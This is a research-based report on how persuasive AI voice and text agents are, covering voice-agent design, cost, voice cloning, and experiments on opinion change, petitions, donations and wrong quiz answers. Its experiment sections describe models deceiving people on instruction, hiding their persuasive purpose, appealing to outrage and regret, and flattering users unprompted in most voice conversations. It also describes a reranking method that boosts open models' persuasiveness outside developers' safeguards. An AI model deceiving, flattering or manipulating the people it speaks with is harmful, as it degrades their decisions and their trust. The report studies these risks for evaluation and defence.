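# AI Manipulation by Phone and Voice: How Effective It Is, How It Is Tested and What Protects Against It

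## What the concern is and how an AI phone call works

A voice agent is an AI system that listens, decides what to say and speaks over a phone line or in an app. Much of the work companies give these agents is mundane. Freight Technologies, a company in Monterrey, Mexico, has software that negotiates the price of carrying a load with truckers over WhatsApp. In its design for phone calls, a voice agent takes over if there is no agreement after half an hour of messages. The agent calls the trucking company, negotiates in Spanish with the same target and maximum price, and can close the deal itself. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reports tests of three versions of the agent on recorded truckers' lines.

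That call need not mislead the trucker, but the concern is that the same technology could mislead people if given other instructions. A voice agent can sound human, adapt to each reply, work for a few dollars an hour and run in many copies at once. Human fraudsters and canvassers also adapt well, but each can hold only one conversation at a time, while a recorded robocall reaches thousands of people but can't answer their questions. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) is about text, but two of its concerns also apply to calls: an AI system can change its tactics in response to what the person says, and no human reviews most of the conversations.

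The concern involves three questions that have to be answered separately: whether AI persuades people, whether it manipulates them, and whether using a voice makes it more effective at either.

### From speech to text to speech

Most voice agents in practical use are chains of separate programs, according to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026). Engineers call such a chain a cascade. Each time the person on the line speaks, it does the following:

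1. A speech recogniser turns the incoming sound into text.
2. A turn detector guesses, largely from silence, whether the person has finished.
3. A large language model, the kind of program behind text chatbots, reads the transcript together with the operator's written instructions and composes a reply. It may first call a tool, for example to check whether a price is allowed.
4. A speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud in a chosen voice.

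The same AI phone system can book a dentist's appointment or ask for a bank code, depending on the operator's instructions.

Cascades have two well-known weaknesses. The transcript omits tone and pace, so the language model receives the same text for a cheerful "fine" and a reluctant one. The turn detector can also misjudge when the speaker has finished. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that guessing too early cuts the speaker off, while guessing too late makes the agent sluggish. In one of the two cascades that Popoca Moran and colleagues tested, the detector wrongly classified the trucker as still talking in 31% of responses and waited the full 2.5-second limit.

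A speech-to-speech model replaces the chain of separate models with one network that takes in audio and produces audio. OpenAI trained GPT-4o this way, and the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that it responded in 320 milliseconds on average. GPT-4o could detect tone, but it still waited for silence before replying, so it could start talking when the speaker had only paused to think.

The current generation of voice models is full duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a model that chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. It also passes hard questions to a larger text model and keeps the conversation going until the answer comes back. *Causal Analysis and Mitigation of Spurious Onsets in Full-Duplex Speech LLMs* (2026) explains how an earlier full-duplex system, Moshi, works. Moshi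 advances three streams in sync: the user's audio, the text of its own words and its own audio. New sound from the user can therefore affect what Moshi says next, even mid-sentence.

Full-duplex models still have to predict when to speak. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares two versions of one model. The version trained on an extra set of fast-paced conversations replied sooner but was worse at waiting through a speaker's hesitations.

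Voice agents can also mishandle small acknowledgements such as "uh-huh", which linguists call backchannels. With default settings, both cascades in the freight tests stopped talking at almost every one. In 5 of 30 calls, they then registered a deal after the recorded trucker had only said "ok" while the agent was talking. GPT-Live did this in none of 15 calls. These counts are small, but they show that a voice agent can commit someone to a bad deal without persuading them of anything.

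### Delay and cost

In human conversation, the most common gap between speakers is under 200 milliseconds. Voice agents are slower, though the measured delay depends on where it is measured. OpenAI published a figure of 0.8 seconds for GPT-Live-1. Popoca Moran and colleagues measured at the listener's end and found a median wait of 2.4 seconds for the same model, compared with 2.6 and 3.1 seconds for the cascades. The two GPT-Live figures are compatible because the model began its answer after 0.8 seconds by its own timestamps, and the audio spent about another 1.4 seconds in the network and in OpenAI's service. Tool calls added roughly a second in all three systems. The tests did not include a real telephone network, which would add more delay.

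Newer models may have narrowed the gap. On 2 December 2026, Google launched Gemini 4 Live, which offers more than 2,000 voices (Li and Crew, 2026, *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*). The independent testing company Artificial Analysis lists it among the fastest models in its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. The figures below are from early December 2026.

| Model (developer) | Seconds to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
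|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Live, high setting (Google) | 0.39 | $4.15 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 (xAI) | 0.81 | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live (Google) | 1.18 | $0.84 |
| GPT-Live-1, with two different text models behind it (OpenAI) | 1.24–1.34 | $4.47–5.83 |

The first audio can be a filler such as "let me check" rather than an answer, and GPT-Live often used such fillers in the freight tests. Speed still seems to matter to listeners, since paid testers in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) tended to prefer the models that responded sooner.

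Developers mostly charge by the minute. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists the voice model at $0.05 a minute, and the text model behind it costs extra. Levytam's *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and Sub-Second Latency* (2026) reports a price of $0.08 a minute for Grok Voice 3.0. At that rate, a thousand three-minute calls cost $240 before telephone charges, and many can take place at the same time.

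### Synthetic and cloned voices

Every voice agent speaks in a synthetic voice, meaning one that a machine generates. Voice cloning produces synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, using a recording of that person. The recording can be short. xAI's *Grok Voice* page offers cloning from less than a minute of natural speech, and Modular, a company that hosts AI models, describes a synthesiser that needs between 2 and 15 seconds. In a cascade, the cloned voice replaces the stock voice in the last step.

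Developers have different rules on voice cloning. xAI lets customers use cloned voices in its voice agents after checking a passphrase and confirming that the speaker matches. OpenAI restricts GPT-Live in ChatGPT to preset voices. It named fraud by impersonation as a risk when it released GPT-4o, and it also tested that model's voice for persuasiveness. Cloning matters much more to a caller who pretends to be someone's daughter than to one who pretends to work at the bank, because few customers know what the bank's staff sound like.

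### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion, its honest form, gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, which they can examine and reject. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or undermining a person's reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues call an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to influence someone by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

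Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. Manipulation can also happen without falsehood, for instance by exploiting guilt that the person really feels. But emotion alone does not make a message manipulative, because sensible decisions often take feelings into account.

Coercion openly forces a choice, typically through a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. On the phone, coercion and manipulation can be hard to tell apart because the threat may be a lie, as when a caller falsely says that the police will come unless the victim pays. El-Sayed and colleagues leave physical coercion aside as beyond current AI, but they list threats among manipulative strategies. Classifying threats as manipulation suits phone fraud better, because the caller usually has no power to carry out the threat and depends on being believed.

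A sales call shows the difference between honest and manipulative persuasion. Suppose a voice agent phones a customer whose broadband contract is about to end and offers a two-year plan for $40 a month. In the honest version, the agent states the price, the term and the cancellation fee, admits when asked that a cheaper plan exists, and offers to ring back tomorrow. In the manipulative version, the agent offers the same plan at the same price but falsely claims that the offer expires when the call ends and that most of the neighbours have signed up. When the customer hesitates, it adds in a worried tone that the connection might be cut off, which is also false.

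Real calls often mix honest persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body. Labelling whole conversations honest or manipulative therefore works badly, so researchers tend to look for individual techniques within them.

### Two kinds of harm and how to measure them

The manipulative broadband call wrongs the customer even if they see through it and hang up. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this process harm, the harm done by trying to subvert someone's reasoning. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off, here with two years of an overpriced plan.

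Either harm can occur without the other. The false deadline might push a customer into a plan that suits them. The honest agent might sell the plan to a customer who doesn't mention that they are moving abroad in a month, which is a bad outcome even though the process was fair. The law does not always follow the process view. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

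Each harm has a matching measure. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how far the model changes beliefs or behaviour when it tries. The Google DeepMind study by Akbulut and colleagues counts manipulative techniques both when the instructions tell the model to use them and when they only give it a goal. The comparison separates what a model can do on request from what it does without being asked.

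If people change their minds after talking to an AI system, its honest arguments may have persuaded them. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A large effect is evidence of persuasion, but showing manipulation requires examining the conversation itself.

### Four uses of a persuasive voice

Fraud is the clearest case. In voice phishing, a caller tries to get money, codes or personal data, nearly always through deception, and victims' losses are clear enough to be counted in the FBI's complaint figures. Political callers try to win votes, change opinions or raise donations. Their calls can be entirely honest, and when they aren't, the harm is harder to describe as a loss to the person called.

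Commercial pressure comes from companies that sell legal products or services. Google Cloud promotes its voice models by citing a customer, 11Sight, whose AI agents book appointments and close sales. A company making such calls has a reputation to protect and must answer to regulators, but it still gains from every extra sale.

The fourth use is influence by an assistant or companion that the person chose to talk to. The person may come back daily, which gives it time to influence them in small, barely noticeable steps. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week speak to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, and that it will monitor GPT-Live for emotional reliance. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* raises the concern that a more human-sounding system will increase emotional dependency among heavy users.

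Evidence from one of these settings transfers poorly to another. Knowing what share of people give a stranger their bank code doesn't help much in predicting what a trusted AI companion could talk them into over six months. The usefulness of a safeguard also depends on the setting. Disclosure (telling people that the caller is an AI) might put the target of a scam on guard, but a companion's user already knows they are talking to an AI.

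### Reading the numbers

Researchers measure a persuader's effect by comparing the people it spoke to with a control group, who did not receive the persuasion attempt. Suppose that support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, rises by 10 points among people who talked to an AI system and by 2 in the control group. The effect is 8 percentage points. The same subtraction works for actions. If 12% of one group donate and 5% of the other, the effect is 7 percentage points, although the share who donate is more than twice as large. The result also depends on what the control group does instead. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs one-sided information cards to read, so the comparison shows how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided written material. A simpler measure, the compliance rate, is the share of people who do what the caller asks, or who say they would. Studies often report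 it without a control group, and it is much easier for people to say they would comply than to do so.

The scale of a calling campaign depends on throughput, which is the amount of content a persuader can deliver in a given time, and exposure, which is how many people answer and stay in the conversation. If an operator places 10,000 calls, 1,000 people stay on the line and the effect among them is 5 percentage points, the calls change what about 50 people do. Cheap agents make it easy to place more calls, but they do not make people answer.

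## Experiments in text: how persuasive conversational AI is

The largest and best-controlled experiments on AI persuasion used typed chat. They provide the baseline for judging whether a model is more persuasive when it speaks than when it writes.

Most of these experiments share a design. The researchers usually recruit and pay participants through the website Prolific. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a language model instructed to argue for the statement, and then rate it again. A control group has a neutral conversation or none. Effects are in percentage points ("points").

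### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. Their three experiments, published in *Science*, collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Conversations changed people's opinions more than single messages did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 9. For GPT-4.5, the shifts were 6.9 and 10.5 points. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had found that interaction was little more persuasive than a single generic message, but their study was much smaller.

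The researchers also varied the models and their instructions to see what raised the effect.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
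| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would change a person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaigner or fraudster could do the same with a freely available model and avoid the developers' safeguards. By contrast, training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations produced no reliable gain in persuasiveness.

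Model size affected persuasiveness less than what developers did after the initial training. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size. That is more than the 3.2-point gain the researchers projected from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

The small gain from personal information is surprising, given the concern about political microtargeting. The models had each person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and party. But this result is weak evidence about fraud, because the experiments tested only whether personal information makes an argument more persuasive. A fraudulent caller who knows someone's account number or grandson's name uses it to make a false identity believable.

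Of the eight sets of instructions, instructions to give facts and evidence worked best. Telling the model to appeal to the person's moral values, or to draw out their views before arguing, worked worse than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals on a sample, judged 81% of the models' claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions.

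The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Even so, people who talked to the most persuasive models received more false information.

### Elections, campaign adverts and different models

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots during elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters moved by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mostly on facts and evidence. In all three countries, those that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

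Lin and colleagues compared their results with those of campaign adverts only by using other researchers' earlier experiments, which had different participants. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) made a direct comparison in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They randomly assigned Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, or converse with a chatbot that argued for the same policy.

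The video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect (22.4), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (20.9), GPT-4.1 (19.0) and Grok 4 (18.8). Claude also had the largest effect when the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage. No model refused to argue its assigned side. These figures are changes in the share of people who support a policy, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0–100 scale.

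The comparison with the advert is uneven because a typical conversation had seven turns and 614 words from the chatbot. It shows which format has a larger effect on people who sit through it, but a campaign can reach far more people with a short video.

Chen and colleagues also reused the facts-and-evidence instruction from the *Science* experiments, with different results. It made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points. A safety test that uses only one instruction may therefore underestimate how persuasive some models can be.

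### AI against expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than skilled people. Across four experiments and 18,978 conversations, humans and AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people. The researchers registered the designs and main analyses in advance and did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI system.

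In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy issues. The AI systems included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, all with instructions to provide information. Five groups of humans competed against them:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary Prolific workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
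| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers sought out strong opponents. The tournament began with 1,154 people and ran for three weeks. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the issues and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The best persuader in each group except the ordinary workers won £1,000.

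The debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. They could also look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured separately in each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after.

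Even the most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI average. Of the people who initially disagreed with the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

The format may have favoured the AI. Canvassers usually work face to face, but here they had to type to strangers. They could not paste in prepared answers or start typing while they waited for a reply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also point out that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better, as might someone the other person already knows and trusts.

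### Why the AI systems won

Elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI systems sent 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore ran a version of the AI with human-like limits, which averaged 55 words per message and 92 seconds per reply.

With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7. The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell by roughly half as much, but people found the slower AI more human.

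The number of claims also predicted persuasion across the experiments. It accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

This is good evidence that throughput explains the AI's lead, but the experiment cannot show whether message length or speed mattered more, because the limits made messages both shorter and slower. The link between persuasion and the number of claims is also only a correlation. Many claims might persuade because each adds a little, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. People might also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining them.

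That last possibility would bring the technique closer to manipulation, since it relies on a mental shortcut. Some results fit it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. But participants may instead have considered the content and believed false claims that sounded plausible.

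A voice agent would need about two minutes to speak 294 words, so it is unclear how much of this advantage carries over to speech.

### Persuading people of wrong answers

Political questions rarely have a correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether someone has been deceived. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quiz questions instead. In the first experiment, 888 people answered ten questions with two options each and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

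People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 55.1%, compared with 62.4% when a human did. Claude was also more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, raising accuracy to 82.4%, compared with 78.0% for humans.

Liu and colleagues also report compliance rates. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude recommended it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. People who worked alone also chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time, so these rates overstate the effect of the deception, and the 15.1-point drop in accuracy is the better measure of it.

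A second experiment used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. It was more successful than humans at promoting wrong answers (34.7% compared with 28.2%), but the difference for right answers could be due to chance. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the first experiment. Both models date from 2024, so the results may understate what current models can do.

Of the text experiments described here, this one comes closest to measuring manipulation. The researchers told the models to create false beliefs, and the models often succeeded, leaving the person worse off. The results therefore show how effective the deception was, but not how often a model would deceive people unprompted.

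Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders in overall compliance, but its lead shrank by roughly one point per question, mainly because people became less likely to follow its wrong answers. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it trusted it less afterwards. The same experience with a human persuader had no clear effect on trust.

People may not become more careful if they never discover the deception. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had participants discuss reasoning questions with AI assistants. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to trust the helpful assistant (67% of the time) more than the unhelpful one (21%). Without that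 feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

Victims of phone fraud usually find out they were deceived after the money has gone, but someone who asks an AI companion whether to leave a job may never find out whether the advice misled them.

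### Opinions and actions

Most of these experiments measured what people thought or answered on a screen, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people acted. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. An AI system tried to persuade participants in the treatment groups to sign a real petition, for example against facial recognition or for better treatment of pigs. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and submit the form.

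People who had talked to a persuasive AI were more likely to sign the petition, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, they also gave an average of £0.08 more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the donations they had raised with that organisation when they could switch them to another charity.

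The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was practically zero (0.05) across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies, which could easily be due to chance.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change their opinions but the least effective way to get signatures, with an effect of 16.2 points. The effect was 21.2 points when the AI helped people plan when and how they would act, and 20.6 points when it led them through a series of growing commitments. The effect was largest, at 23.7 points, when the AI could choose among all the techniques.

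The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it is based on only eight or 15 data points and the eight strategies had fairly similar effects on signing. Even a real relationship would be hard to detect. But opinions also shifted mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters, whom the AI got to act on a view they already held.

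A test that measures only opinions would miss that second effect. If a developer released whichever of two model versions changed opinions less, that version could still be better at getting people to sign, donate or buy. The problem is greater for fraud, where the caller wants a payment or a code and doesn't need to change the victim's opinions. For example, a caller posing as the victim's bank may only need to give a reason to act quickly, because the victim already trusts the bank.

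The petition experiments also show that persuasion can come close to manipulation. The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. One strategy used vivid descriptions of injustice to provoke outrage, and another had people imagine how much they would regret doing nothing. Such appeals can be fair if the facts are true, but hiding a model's purpose denies people information they would want before deciding how far to trust it.

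### Donations against professional fundraisers

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared how well AI and humans persuade people to donate to the charity Save the Children. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants chatted with a canvasser, with Claude Opus 4.6 or, in the control group, with an AI about an unrelated topic. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what individual donations achieve, whereas giving facts about the issue had worked best for changing opinions.

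Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. Claude raised both the share of people who gave and the average gift among donors, though the increase in the average gift was larger. Participants also rated Claude more empathetic than the canvassers.

The experiment shows that AI can outperform professionals at getting small donations in a chat window. But a pound just earned from a survey is easy to give away, and Save the Children is a well-known charity, so we can't tell from this result whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings.

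### How long the effects last

In the *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered the questions a second time, 5 to 10 months after their conversations.

By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to tell apart from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance.

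Slow fading matters most for beliefs and votes. A campaign that reaches people in the last week before an election needs the effect to last only a few days, and a scam needs it to last only until the victim transfers the money. For an assistant or companion, it matters more whether repeated conversations renew or strengthen the effect, which these experiments did not test.

### Would people listen if nobody paid them?

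The main objection to all this evidence is that paid participants have agreed to read what the chatbot writes. Outside a study, most people would close the chat window, so the number who read the arguments may matter more than how good the arguments are.

The cost of changing someone's mind depends on both the cost of getting people into a conversation and the share of them it persuades. If it costs $5 to get one person into a conversation and 10% of people change their minds, each changed mind costs $50. If getting someone to talk costs $20, each changed mind costs $200 with the same chatbot.

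In a 2025 paper on the risks that persuasive chatbots pose to democracies, Chen, Kalla, Le and three other researchers estimated that persuading one voter costs $48–74 with a chatbot and about $100 with conventional campaigning, including the cost of reaching people. But they judged conventional campaigns much easier to expand. The chatbot they studied, from the Claude 3.5 generation, was about as persuasive as campaign adverts. Newer models are more persuasive than adverts, which should lower the cost per persuaded voter if people are no harder to reach.

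The researchers who ran the large experiments accept much of the objection. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the need for people's voluntary attention as a critical bottleneck. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that conversations like theirs, which typically lasted 14 minutes in the opinion experiments, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may matter more than choosing the right technique.

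They also respond to some of these concerns. In the *Science* experiments, participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven turns on average. Effects that last for months are hard to explain if people were only saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Even if the size of an effect changes outside a survey, comparisons between models or instructions may still hold. Earlier research has found that effects among online workers closely track those in nationally representative samples.

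These replies make it likely that the changes of mind were real, but they can't show how many people would listen without being paid. Someone who stays for seven turns in a study they chose to join might not stay on the line with an unknown caller.

People outside a study may also start out more suspicious of the source. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Those who first received a short message that the chatbot was politically biased against their side were persuaded less. Most experiments give participants no such reason for doubt, but a real campaign's opponents would.

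The objection is strongest for unexpected sales and political calls, which people can end at once. People can hang up on fraudsters too, but fraudsters may need only a few to stay on the line, and they can hold attention with a false emergency, which the experiments did not use. The objection is weakest for assistants and companions, because users start those conversations themselves. Trials on real calls, including debt-collection calls, can test the question more directly because the people who answer have not signed up for a study.

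## Experiments on whether a spoken voice adds to persuasion

Adding a voice could make an AI system more persuasive or less. A voice can sound warm or authoritative, and a phone call creates time pressure because the other side expects an answer within seconds. But speech is slow, and AI's advantage in text seems to come from delivering a lot of information quickly.

No large experiment has yet randomly assigned people to interact with the same AI persuader by speech or by text, so the evidence for both expectations is indirect.

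### How much a voice agent can say

When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with expert humans, the AI wrote 294 words per reply over 6.5 turns, or about 1,900 words per conversation. Saying that aloud at 150 words a minute would take nearly 13 minutes without a pause. The typed conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, so a voice agent that said as much in the same time would leave the other person little more than a minute to talk.

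The version of the AI with human-like limits sent about 55 words every 92 seconds and was 4.2 points less persuasive than the version without them. A speaker can say 230 words in 92 seconds, so speech falls between the two text conditions in how fast it delivers words. The middle row of the table is an estimate for a 14-minute call in which the voice agent talks half the time.

| Persuader | Words per conversation | Checkable claims | Effect compared with fast text |
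|---|---|---|---|
| Fast text AI | about 1,900 | about 37 | – |
| Voice agent (estimate) | about 1,050 | 20–36 | 0–2 points lower |
| Slowed text AI | about 350 | about 12 | 4.2 points lower |

The number of claims is given as a range because it depends on how concise the agent is. A voice agent as wordy as the fast AI, which made one checkable claim every 52 words, would fit in 20 claims. One as concise as the slowed AI, which made one every 29 words, would fit in 36. The last column assumes that persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues fitted their results on that scale.

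This is an inference, since the experiment did not test speech. It assumes that people take in spoken claims as well as written ones, but listeners can't skim or reread, and missing some claims would weaken the effect. But a listener busy keeping up also has less time to think of objections. The slowed AI kept people waiting for a minute and a half between messages, which may have made it less persuasive, and a voice agent has no such gaps.

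People also use more words when they speak than when they type. *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (Jain and Wang, 2026) analysed 957 debates between business students and an AI that took the opposite side. Students used about 263 more words per debate when they spoke, or nearly two minutes of a call. They chose whether to speak or type, but 92% did both during the term, and the estimate adjusts for differences between students and between debate topics.

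The limit on information may matter little to a caller who wants the listener to do something. In the second petition experiment by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, strategies that left people feeling they had learned more also changed more opinions, but did not reliably produce more signatures.

### Spoken conversations that changed opinions

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a spoken conversation with an AI can change people's opinions. The researchers asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most participants then talked to GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, and the person and the model could interrupt each other. The researchers told one version of the model to hold the view that feminism had not gone far enough and another to hold the opposite view, and they gave a third no position. They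 did not tell any version to persuade. The control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which let the researchers account for the effect of thinking aloud about the topic.

The AI that argued that feminism had not gone far enough moved opinions by 0.96 in its direction, equivalent to 9.6 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI that argued the opposite moved them by only 0.38. The version that took no position still moved people 0.37 towards the view that feminism had not gone far enough.

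The 9.6 points are close to the roughly 9 points that GPT-4o achieved in typed conversations about British politics, but the topics, questions, instructions and control groups all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that voice and text are equally persuasive. The researchers limited each spoken reply to 125 tokens, or roughly 95 words, and a whole conversation averaged 1,310 words. A voice agent can evidently change opinions on some topics without giving 300-word replies.

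The difference between the two sides seems to have come from the arguments. A second AI model, checked against human coders, analysed the transcripts. The persuading AI introduced new evidence in 98% of conversations when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough and in 88% when it argued the opposite. When people disagreed with this opposite position, the AI addressed their reasons only 24.5% of the time and otherwise tended to deflect. Good arguments for that position may be scarcer, or the model's training may have made it worse at giving them. With one topic and one model, the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

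Frantzi and colleagues also looked at sycophancy, which they defined as flattering people or softening disagreement until their view goes unchallenged. People whose conversations were sycophantic enjoyed them more, felt the AI agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. This is only weak evidence against the idea that warmth persuades, because about nine in ten conversations were sycophantic and the researchers did not vary sycophancy at random. The finding also concerns the warmth of the AI's words, which a text chatbot can match, rather than the sound of its voice.

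People rated the AI as about equally persuasive whichever side it took, although arguing for one side had more than twice the effect on them. Asking people how persuasive they found a caller is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they think or do before and after the call.

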